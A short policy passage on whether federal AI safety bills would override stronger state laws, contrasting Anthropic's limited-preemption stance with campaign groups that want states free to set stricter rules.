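Federal rules could also weaken protection if they replace stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. Anthropic wants federal law to override state law only on the safety functions it covers, leaving states free to act on matters such as child safety. The campaign groups want states to keep the right to set stricter rules on everything. None of the three newer bills overrides stronger state laws. Keeping those laws in place would mean more paperwork for companies, but Illinois could keep its audits if Congress passed something weaker.
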